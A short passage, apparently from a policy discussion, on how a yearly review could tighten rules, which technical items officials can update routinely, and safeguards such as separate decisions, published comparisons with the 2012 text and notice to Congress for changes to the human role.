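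A yearly review can also tighten rules, for instance after an accident, and correct flaws that might have remained for years under the old schedule. Its effect depends largely on what officials can change routinely. Test methods, technical definitions and the list of responsible offices need frequent updates. Changes to the human role could require a separate decision, with a published comparison against the 2012 text and advance notice to Congress. Officials could also let every relaxation expire after a year unless they renew it.
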